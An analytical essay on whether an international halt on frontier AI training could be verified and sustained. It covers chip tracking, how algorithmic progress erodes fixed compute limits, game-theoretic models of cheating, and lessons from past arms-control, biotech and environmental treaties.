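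The devices that Baker and colleagues want to develop could ease this conflict by reporting whether a data centre had broken a rule without showing anyone its models or data. Governments could then allow closer checks while revealing less. If the devices didn't work, inspectors would have to rely on the kind of access that governments are most likely to refuse.

Governments may also hesitate to use the powers they have. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and that country cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

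### Trials that could settle the technical dispute

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes, and for exercises in which friendly experts try to defeat the equipment. Companies and government AI institutes could begin this work without waiting for a treaty. At a working data centre, one team could run both permitted and forbidden jobs while inspectors tried to tell them apart. Another team could try to extract trade secrets from what the inspectors collected.

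If the inspectors caught 30 out of 40 staged violations, with few false alarms and no leaks, it would be much harder to argue that verification is impossible. If they caught five, their success rate would be 12.5%, half the rate that even the simple calculation above requires.

A separate trial could test how well chips can be tracked. One team would estimate a country's stock from factory and sales records, and another would visit the sites and count the chips. Plan A depends on tracing about 98.5% of chips, and a large gap between the two totals would cast serious doubt on whether that is possible. A close match would be less conclusive, because both teams might have missed the same hidden chips.

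American and allied engineers could run the early trials. Before a treaty relied on the equipment, Chinese engineers would need to inspect it and try to break it too, because Beijing would have little reason to trust results from a device that only Americans had tested.

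## Whether limits weaken as chips and algorithms improve

Even if inspectors could count every chip and check every training run, better algorithms would let developers train more capable models each year without exceeding a fixed compute limit. Scher and colleagues, who set the MIRI draft's ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, rely on an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

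### The arithmetic of a fixed limit

If a model takes C operations to train today, an equally capable one will take C / 3ᵗ after t years. For 10²⁴ to fall to 10²², 3ᵗ has to reach 100, so

t = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

The draft allows anyone to train with up to 10²² FLOP without approval. After 4.2 years, then, people could use that much compute to train models as capable as the ones the draft bans today.

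The draft also leaves groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Sixteen H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) if they ran at half their theoretical speed using a fast, low-precision number format. The table shows how long they would need to train a model that matches one requiring 10²⁴ FLOP today, if training methods become three times as efficient each year and each run keeps the methods it started with.

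| Training starts | Compute needed (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| In 1 year | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| In 2 years | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| In 3 years | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| In 4.2 years | 10²² | 1 week |

The owner of such a cluster would do best to wait about nine months before starting, and would then finish about 20 months from now. The run would still be illegal without approval, but inspectors would not be watching the chips.

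This does not mean that 16 chips could produce a superintelligence in 20 months, because the draft's ceiling includes a safety margin. But that margin shrinks as methods improve. Nobody knows the real danger level, but if it is 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, a run at the legal ceiling could match it after 6.3 years of improvement.

Governments could tighten the limits as methods improve, but not for long. To keep the same protection, they would have to cut the largest cluster allowed without monitoring to a third of its size each year, from 16 H100s to a single one in two and a half years. After that they would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

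Better chips weaken the limits less than better algorithms do, because the draft measures clusters by their computing power, so a faster chip counts as more than one H100. But computing power per dollar also grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. At that rate, a cluster that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $170,000 after 4.2 years, and many more people could afford one.

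### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models and is quite uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compares models of similar ability and finds yearly reductions in compute of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10. That comparison is based on little data, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

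| Yearly improvement | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP to fall to 10²² | Time for a 16-chip limit to shrink to one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 4.0 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed limit would lose most of its force well before a decades-long halt ended. The estimates are also based on models released before 2026. Scher and Thiergart point out that better methods come largely from ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early. In September, Amodei warned that AI was already speeding up the development of its successors, which suggests that this automation has begun.

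The usual estimates of algorithmic progress may be too high for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes could account for most of the progress measured between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced LSTMs, an older design for language models, with transformers, and found a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Both changes help large runs much more than small ones. Developers' compute budgets were growing about fourfold a year at the time, so some of what looked like steady improvement in methods may have come from using the same methods at a larger scale.

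If much of this improvement depends on scale, a ceiling that keeps training runs small would also keep much of it out of reach. If small runs became only 1.5 times more efficient each year, the compute needed to match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 11 years to fall to 10²² FLOP, instead of 4.2. But researchers could still discover methods in small experiments and use them later in large runs. Scher cites an estimate that about half the methods in two leading models originated in small experiments. Dependence on scale therefore makes a hidden laboratory less dangerous, but does little to reduce the danger from a government that takes over its own largest data centres.

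A sudden advance could also disrupt any schedule for tightening the limits. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. They worry that an approach quite different from today's might need far less compute and arrive with little warning. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that huge improvements that work far below frontier scale have been rare. That suggests one is unlikely in any single year, but more likely over a thirty-year halt.

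### Gan's model of a shrinking response window

Chips also accumulate while an agreement is in force. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models what this does to a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader, which at first supplies 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so catching up takes longer than six months. At steady research speeds,

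catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the follower's copied progress divided by the progress it makes itself. If u is 4, a six-month lead takes about 12 months to close. The full model, in which research speeds up over time, also starts at 12 months.

If both countries pause while their computing power keeps doubling every six months, neither country's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same. But a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and can catch up faster. Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so a country's research capacity doubles each year.

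The catch-up time is the leader's response window, because the leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme before the follower overtakes it. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring. In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country about

10.3 / w,

where w is the window in months. Each country values a joint pause at 2.5 and a race at 1, so neither will pay more than 1.5.

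| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, the two countries could still deter cheating, but each would rather race than bear the cost. Gan then changes the assumptions one at a time.

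| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

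Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. Gan assumes it cuts the risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which gives each country more to lose by cheating and more reason to pay for inspections. Halving the cost of monitoring would protect almost all of the planned three-year pause. By month 31.8, the restart is so close that a cheater would no longer have time to catch up.

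These dates depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's scenario and chose the payoffs. There is no evidence for how to set two of the most important inputs, the values that a government places on survival and on control over the future. The results are also sensitive to the assumed danger. When Gan uses the scenario's much higher risks, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond is not believable. Cooperation then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

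The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to build AI better than the best human experts. The shrinking window matters much less if a temporary lead brings little advantage.

The general point is more convincing than the dates. Two governments could keep every promise and still become more nervous, because each would know that the other could break out faster than before. In the model, the window shrinks only because computing power grows, so it would stop shrinking if the number of chips stopped growing. It would also shrink more slowly under Plan A than in Gan's example. By Plan A's figures, which Forethought quotes, computing power would double only every one to three years from 2034 to 2040.

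### What happens if a restraint collapses

The compute overhang that Belrose warned about could be large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If chips and budgets kept growing at that rate through a five-year pause, the first run afterwards could use about 3,000 times as much compute as the last one before it. Companies might buy fewer chips if they had no new models to train, but they would still want many to run the existing ones.

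The AI Futures Project calls a complete shutdown of frontier development "Plan S", and thinks that even a well-run one could plausibly collapse within a decade or so and lead to another dangerous race. Part of the reason, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, inspections can no longer replace trust, because "anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers". Governments could easily slow the improvement of chips and methods, but might need authoritarian measures to stop it.

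Plan A would therefore use the time to have stronger AIs do alignment research, so that the world would have the results even if an agreement failed after a few years. But the team is not confident that its plan would last. According to *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the team's analysis gives Plan A's agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, an agreement would have only a 27% chance of lasting twenty years intact. Those are poor odds for a halt meant to last decades, but a ten-year plan with an almost even chance of failure also needs to leave the world safe if it fails.

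Forethought's "dry tinder" critique is that the chips built under Plan A could compress a year of uncontrolled AI progress into less than a day by 2040. AI methods would accumulate too. Companies would have to publish even the methods that regulators forbade, so a government that left the agreement could start using all of them at once. More companies and countries would also be able to start a burst of rapid progress, and a government that feared someone else was about to do so would be tempted to go first.

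How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without Plan A. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the plan holds and 60% if it collapses. With a 48% chance of collapse, the overall risk is about 31%. The plan would then more than halve the risk for someone who puts it at 70% without a deal, but roughly triple it for someone who puts it at 10%. Forethought makes the same point.

Forethought's alternative is to freeze the number of chips and rely on better methods. Secret projects could copy those methods, and developers might have to use smaller models, which may need to reason in a form that people cannot follow. With plenty of chips, developers can use very large models that reason in readable text. Forethought is unsure which option is safer, but would start by limiting chips because that is easier to reverse. Governments can add data centres later, but few owners would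 agree to destroy profitable ones.

### Limiting research or dismantling chip production

Supporters of a halt answer the threshold arithmetic by proposing to restrict the research behind the improvements. If the yearly rate of improvement fell in proportion to the amount of research, halving the research would double the 4.2 years to 8.4. If a ban cut research to 10% of its former level, the top of Scher's speculative range, the same loosening would take about 42 years. A halt meant to last decades therefore depends on the research ban, which is the hardest part of the draft to verify. Officials would have some warning if the ban was failing, because they would test the medium-sized models the draft still allows and could see whether they were improving.

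A research ban would not limit the supply of chips. The draft lets factories keep making them, although its Executive Council could cap yearly production to prevent stockpiling. Without a cap, chips would accumulate during a long halt and could allow rapid AI progress if the halt ended. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years.

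Some supporters of a halt would go further and dismantle chip production. The supply chain is narrow enough to make this conceivable. AI chips depend on TSMC, ASML, and a special kind of fast memory that two or three companies dominate. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments shut down the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country that wanted to break the halt might need a decade or more to rebuild. Its rivals would have years to respond, instead of the months in Gan's model.

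The authors still decided against it, because chips are useful for running today's AI and they think inspectors can track the chips. If tracking failed, they would consider banning production of new AI chips. This ban need not stop phone production, since AI chips are easy to tell apart from phone chips by their large, fast memory and other specialised parts. Destroying the factories would do much more damage, because some of them also make phone chips.

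Dismantling could also make hidden chips more valuable. A secret stock of 150,000 H100s is small beside 10 million legal ones, but could be the world's most powerful cluster if everyone else had destroyed theirs. This matters most to those who fear a rival gaining an advantage. For Scher and colleagues, who fear that any superintelligence would kill everyone, the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so a hidden stock would be just as dangerous if the 10 million legal chips still existed. Dismantling would also stop working if better methods made ordinary computers sufficient for building dangerous AI, so it would still need a ban on research.

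| Approach | Chips | Methods | What a collapse would release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Keep growing in number | Published, with dangerous ones banned | Far more computing power and the banned methods |
| Forethought's alternative | No new ones | Improve slowly | Better methods, but little extra computing power |
| The MIRI draft | Continue, with a possible cap | Most research on general AI banned | Any chips built during the halt |
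| Dismantling | Shut down, along with the industry | Research banned | Very little for perhaps a decade |

### Facts that would help decide between them

Researchers could already measure how quickly methods improve for small training runs. They could train models with 2023 methods and 2026 methods, using the same compute for each, and repeat the comparison at several sizes up to 10²² FLOP. Each of the largest runs would take 16 H100s about a week. If the newer methods helped small runs nearly as much as large ones, a halt without a strict research ban would weaken within a few years. If most of the gains appeared only in large runs, limits on compute could last much longer and governments could leave more research unrestricted.

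The dry tinder critique depends heavily on how much faster AIs can do AI research when they have more chips. Plan A expects each tenfold increase in compute to make this research five times faster. At that rate, a ten-thousandfold increase would shorten a year of research to about 14 hours. If each tenfold increase only doubled the speed, the same research would take about 23 days, which is still alarming but gives governments some time to act. Companies could improve this estimate by giving AI research agents different amounts of compute and comparing how much they achieve, though only for today's models.

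The choice between Plan A and a halt with a cap on chip production also depends on whether stronger AIs help with alignment. If supervised models near human level produced safety methods that outside researchers could check, Plan A would have a lasting benefit even if the deal failed early. If the models produced mostly persuasive nonsense, the world would have accepted the danger of many more chips for very little benefit, and the halt would be the better choice.

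## How long past bans, treaties and AI rules have lasted

Governments and scientists have tried to restrain other technologies before AI. Some restraints have lasted decades, while others collapsed within three years or never began. Restraints seem to last longer when the people giving up a technology gain little from it, when outsiders can detect violations, and when a substitute exists.

| Restraint | How long it lasted | Value of what it restricted | Could outsiders see violations? | Was there a substitute? |
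|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Never began | Very high | Partly | No |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 56 years so far | Very high | Partly | For some, an ally's protection |
| New START | 15 years | High | Yes, while inspections ran | Partly, other weapons |
| Iran nuclear deal | Under 3 years before the US left | High | Yes, with inspectors | For fuel, but not for a bomb |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 51 years so far, with massive cheating | Disputed | No | Yes, nuclear weapons |
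| Landmine treaty | 27 years so far, with five exits | Moderate, but high near Russia | Mostly | Partly |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | 7 months | High | Yes, within a small field | No |
| US gain-of-function pause | 3 years | Disputed | Yes, through grants | Partly |
| Bans on human cloning | Up to 29 years so far | Low | Probably, in time | Yes, fertility treatment |
| Nuclear power phase-outs | 8 to 30 years before a reversal | High | Yes | Yes, at a cost |
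| Montreal Protocol | 37 years so far | Moderate | Yes, in the air | Yes |

Restrictions on general AI would be hard to sustain because the technology is extremely valuable, inspectors can detect a data centre more easily than they can tell what it is computing, and narrow tools would replace only some of what people want from general AI.

### Nuclear weapons

The Baruch Plan failed largely because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over whether international control or American disarmament should come first. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. No country would be able to veto penalties for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first,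 and refused to give up its veto. It tested its own bomb in August 1949. China could make much the same objection to an AI agreement that stopped new training while American companies still had the best models.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) got around this problem by letting the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons for the time being. According to Reuters' *Factbox-What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026), it recognises the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 and expects them to take steps towards phasing out their arsenals. The treaty aims to stop nuclear weapons from spreading and guarantees every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Roughly thirty countries have started or considered a weapons programme,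 and most gave it up, including South Africa, which dismantled six finished bombs.

Many countries could stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they had a substitute for their own bombs. West Germany and Japan, for example, could rely on American ones. Plan A similarly offers other countries access to AI and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. This is a sensible way to make a treaty last, but it works only while the countries without the technology trust the ones that have it.

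Better technology has slowly weakened the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Early uranium enrichment plants were enormous and used as much electricity as a city. Gas centrifuges later let Pakistan, Iran and North Korea enrich uranium in much smaller buildings. That change took decades, whereas a fixed limit on AI compute could become mostly ineffective within a few years.

North Korea is the only country that has left the NPT. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran could also leave. In September 2026 Western governments proposed reporting it to the UN Security Council for breaching its obligations, which would be the first such report in 20 years. A month later, Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described Iran as facing a decision about whether to stay, while the United States was still at war with it. One exit in 56 years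 is a good record for a treaty that restricts something so valuable. But the NPT has always allowed some countries to have the bomb, so its record shows that many countries can hold back for a long time but doesn't show that a complete ban would last.

### Arms treaties that ran out or lost a party

The United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear weapons under START from 1994 to 2009, and then under New START from 2011. New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed inspections to verify compliance. It was the latest of several treaties that helped cut the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks.

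Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, cites an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. The treaty ran for ten years and allowed one five-year extension. The two governments had already used that extension, so the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

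Before New START expired, Russia offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. American officials complained that the old limits left out Russia's large stock of short-range nuclear weapons and did nothing about China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage", saying that the two larger powers should cut first. When the treaty expired, the United States and Russia faced no limits on their arsenals for the first time in decades (Sobhan, 2026, *New START*).

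New START ended mainly because the United States was no longer willing to accept limits that did not bind China. Limiting only the United States and Russia had made sense in 2010, but no longer did by 2026. An AI agreement between the United States and China would face the same problem if another country reached the frontier of AI development, probably in much less than fifteen years. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the MIRI draft cites as a precedent, also ended because a member wanted different terms. Japan demanded a fleet as large as the American and British ones, gave notice in 1934, and was free of the limits at the end of 1936.

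An expiry date makes a treaty easier to end because opponents only have to do nothing. Expiry does not always start an arms race. Neither the United States nor Russia rushed to build up its arsenal during the fourteen months between START I and New START. In February 2026 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the expired New START limits as long as the United States did. Such restraint is fragile because both countries keep spare warheads that they could load onto existing missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told the Senate that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States began adding warheads. Chips would similarly pile up during an AI pause, available for use if it ended.

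The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this "useful but woefully insufficient" and notes that the same countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. No negotiations on new limits on nuclear weapons are under way. Plan A needs at least two of these governments to reach a much more complicated agreement.

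The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had good inspections and still failed. It lifted sanctions in return for limits meant to lengthen the time Iran would need to make a bomb from two or three months to a year, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Main provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal abandoned by Trump* (2026). In the terms of the AI debate, this lengthened the response window. International inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018 and brought back sanctions. Iran began to breach the limits in 2019, UN sanctions returned in 2025, and Reuters now describes the deal as effectively dead.

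The Iran nuclear deal is probably the most worrying precedent for supporters of an AI agreement. Most research on verification is about how to catch the other side cheating, but the first party to leave this deal was the United States, after it elected a new president. Barack Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, so his successor could leave without anyone's consent. Ratification would have made leaving more awkward but not impossible, since American presidents have also withdrawn from ratified arms treaties. A twenty-year AI halt would give several presidents the chance to withdraw.

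### Biological weapons and landmines

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, and almost every country is still a member. It bans developing or possessing biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

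Western governments had suspicions but little proof until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect. The convention stayed in force despite cheating on an enormous scale, so its survival is very little evidence that it worked. The case does support offering rewards and asylum to whistleblowers on secret AI projects, since a defector exposed a programme that satellites could not. But Pasechnik defected 14 years into the convention, and many AI researchers expect a decisive breakout to take much less time.

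The United States ended its biological weapons program after President Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. He did so partly because American nuclear weapons already deterred attacks and germs were unreliable on a battlefield. A country can give up a weapon much more easily when it adds little to what the country already has, and no government in 2026 thinks advanced AI adds so little.

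Some countries have openly left the landmine treaty, which came into force in 1999 and bans anti-personnel mines completely. Member countries have destroyed more than 55 million of these mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The United States, Russia and China never joined, but for years even the main holdouts mostly avoided using them.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine made mines more valuable to Russia's neighbours. In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and the last of these withdrawals took effect on 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. The American defence secretary has also lifted a 2022 restriction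 on where US forces may use them.

The treaty does not let a country leave while it is fighting a war. This rule was meant to keep the ban in force when it mattered most, but it also gives governments that fear a war a reason to leave before it begins. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave, so it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty. The other members replied that they recognise no such right. The MIRI draft has a comparable rule that a country must give up or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. Leaders who expected a crisis might therefore leave early.

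Even so, 162 countries remain in the treaty, and most of them have no threatening neighbour and little use for landmines. Landmine Monitor (2025) reports that the states using mines extensively included Myanmar and Russia, neither of which ever joined. A ban can keep nearly all its members and still fail in the few places where someone badly wants the weapon. That failure is serious but limited for landmines, whereas supporters of a halt on superintelligence believe that failure in a single place would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

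### Pauses that scientists and funders called

Supporters of an AI pause often cite the recombinant DNA moratorium. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some worried about creating a dangerous new microbe by accident. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with safety rules, under which riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

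Scientists kept to the moratorium for reasons that would not all apply to AI. It lasted only seven months and its purpose was clear. The field was small, most of its members depended on public money, and no industry had billions of dollars at stake. The moratorium is a good precedent for the kind of pause Patel would accept, with a purpose and an end in sight, but it provides very little evidence about whether a twenty-year halt would last.

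Gain-of-function research alters a virus in ways that may make it more infectious or more deadly, usually to learn how it might evolve. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to stop such work on bird flu for 60 days. The pause lasted a year because governments needed more than 60 days to write new rules. A regulator who found a real problem during Amodei's proposed wait of 60–90 days between generations of AI models might also need much more time.

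In October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories, the White House stopped funding some gain-of-function research on flu, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once officials had a system for reviewing new proposals. Less than eight years later, in May 2025, Trump ordered another. The first pause held because a few agencies controlled the money. It did not bind private companies or other countries, and officials soon exempted some projects. Frontier AI companies mostly use private money, so a government could not stop them by withholding funds.

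Human reproductive cloning has stayed out of use for longer. After British scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people. There is still no confirmed case, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. The bans have faced little pressure, because cloning usually fails and often harms the animals that survive, and couples who want a child have better options. The United States doesn't even have a federal law against it. The 29-year record would be much more impressive if cloning had offered armies or investors an enormous advantage.

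### Nuclear power and the ozone layer

Nuclear power is a closer match for AI than cloning is, because it was valuable and legal when several countries decided to give it up. Most of these decisions followed an accident, and many did not last. In 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Swedes voted for a phase-out that parliament then scheduled for 2010. In 2010 parliament instead allowed new reactors to replace old ones. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003 and repealed it in 2025. Italy rejected nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and again in 2011, three months after Fukushima. The Italian government has since been preparing to bring it back.

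Germany reversed its policy on phasing out nuclear power twice. A 2002 law limited how long reactors could run, and in 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended those limits. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Merkel returned to the phase-out within months. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and soaring energy prices delayed the closure of the last three reactors, but only from the end of 2022 to April 2023.

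These countries could do without nuclear power because they could burn gas, import electricity or build wind farms. Politicians changed their minds when gas grew expensive and climate change became a bigger concern, which made the drawbacks more obvious. A restraint on AI would probably face a stronger version of this problem, because voters would read about what less restricted countries were doing with it. But Germany also shows that a physical closure can last longer than a law, because a new government can repeal a phase-out quickly but can't easily restart a dismantled reactor. This strengthens the case of those halt supporters who would dismantle chip production.

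The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a ban that became stricter with time. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. By 1992 they had agreed to phase them out completely, and every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty. The world has eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls.

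Several things kept the ozone treaty going. Chemical companies had less reason to resist because they could sell substitutes. Richer countries paid poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside. A two-thirds majority can also speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical for all members without another round of ratification. The MIRI draft would need both the United States and China to agree before tightening its compute limit. The ozone treaty's voting rule is the better model, though neither power is likely to let other countries outvote it on AI.

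CFCs can also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although production was supposed to have stopped. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Monitoring the air revealed the problem without factory inspections, but it took about six years. The ozone layer could withstand that delay, but it would be too long for an AI agreement with a response window of a few months.

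### What a handful of cases can't show

Either side of the debate can support its position by choosing which past cases to cite. Supporters of a halt tend to mention cloning and the ozone layer, while opponents mention New START and Soviet germ weapons. Leaving out nuclear power, where countries differ, the table has ten cases, and five of them have lasted at least twenty years. If Soviet cheating makes the Biological Weapons Convention a failure, the count falls to four out of ten. If the two scientific pauses are excluded because nobody meant them to last, the count is five out of eight. The success rate therefore ranges from 40% to 63%, depending on how the cases are classified.

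These ten cases are not a random sample, and even if they were, five successes out of ten would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 19% and 81%. People remember the weapons that armies built and the treaties that collapsed, but rarely hear about weapons that governments considered and dropped, such as the ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, or the radioactive dust that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all looked into spreading over their enemies. Including these would make the record look more encouraging, but historians would then have to work out whether the governments had shown restraint or had merely decided that the weapons were useless.

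A halt on AI has to contend with methods that get cheaper each year, and possibly with AIs that help to develop those methods. The historical record can show how treaties cope with elections, wars and new rivals, but it contains no case of a banned technology that could improve itself.

### The review of treaty effects

Collecting every study that meets a fixed standard is one way to avoid cherry-picking. A team at York University in Canada did this for international treaties and published the results in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, as Steven Hoffman, who led the work, explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. About 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine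 their results statistically, and the final analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

Because the studies measured different outcomes, such as trade, child labour and pollution, the team converted each result to a common scale, which showed whether the treaty had moved the outcome in the intended direction and how clearly. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effect. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had, as groups, no measurable effect, and some may have done harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with an increase in child labour, possibly because repressive governments signed it for the prestige and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

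In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman examined which treaty features made a difference outside trade and finance. They found that only enforcement did, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. They conclude that future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort, unless they concern trade or finance.

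This supports the case for real penalties in an AI agreement, and counts against declarations like the one that twenty-two countries adopted in September. It also suggests that inspections may achieve little if countries face no penalty for failing them. But "oversight" in these treaties often means a committee that reads governments' reports about themselves, which is very different from inspectors counting chips. Enforcement may also look more effective than it is, because governments probably accept penalties most readily in treaties they already intend to keep.

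The finding on security treaties is weaker than it sounds. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties either have not worked or have not been studied rigorously enough to show that they did. A treaty like the NPT is hard to test statistically because nearly every country has joined and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The average for a group of treaties can also hide a major success. Environmental treaties as a whole showed no measurable effect, yet few experts doubt that the Montreal Protocol helped save the ozone layer.

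Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus that agreements among fewer than about five countries tended to do better than those with hundreds of signatories. The review covered only treaties with more than two members, so this finding may not apply to two-country agreements such as New START or a deal between Washington and Beijing.

Studies in the review found the largest effects around the time governments signed a treaty, much smaller ones at ratification, and none when it came into legal force. The researchers think the negotiations themselves may change behaviour, because officials meet, campaigners get involved and newspapers pay attention. If so, an AI agreement might have its greatest effect in its first year or two and then need something else to sustain it. The review can't confirm this, because it compared studies that measured effects from different points and did not follow each treaty over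 time. Countries that had already changed their behaviour before ratification would also show little further change afterwards.

### AI's own short record

Most rules made specifically for AI have not lasted long enough for anyone to measure such effects. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office in January 2025. He did so even though it only required companies to report their work, not to stop it, and cost them very little to follow. He needed no vote in Congress because it was an executive order.

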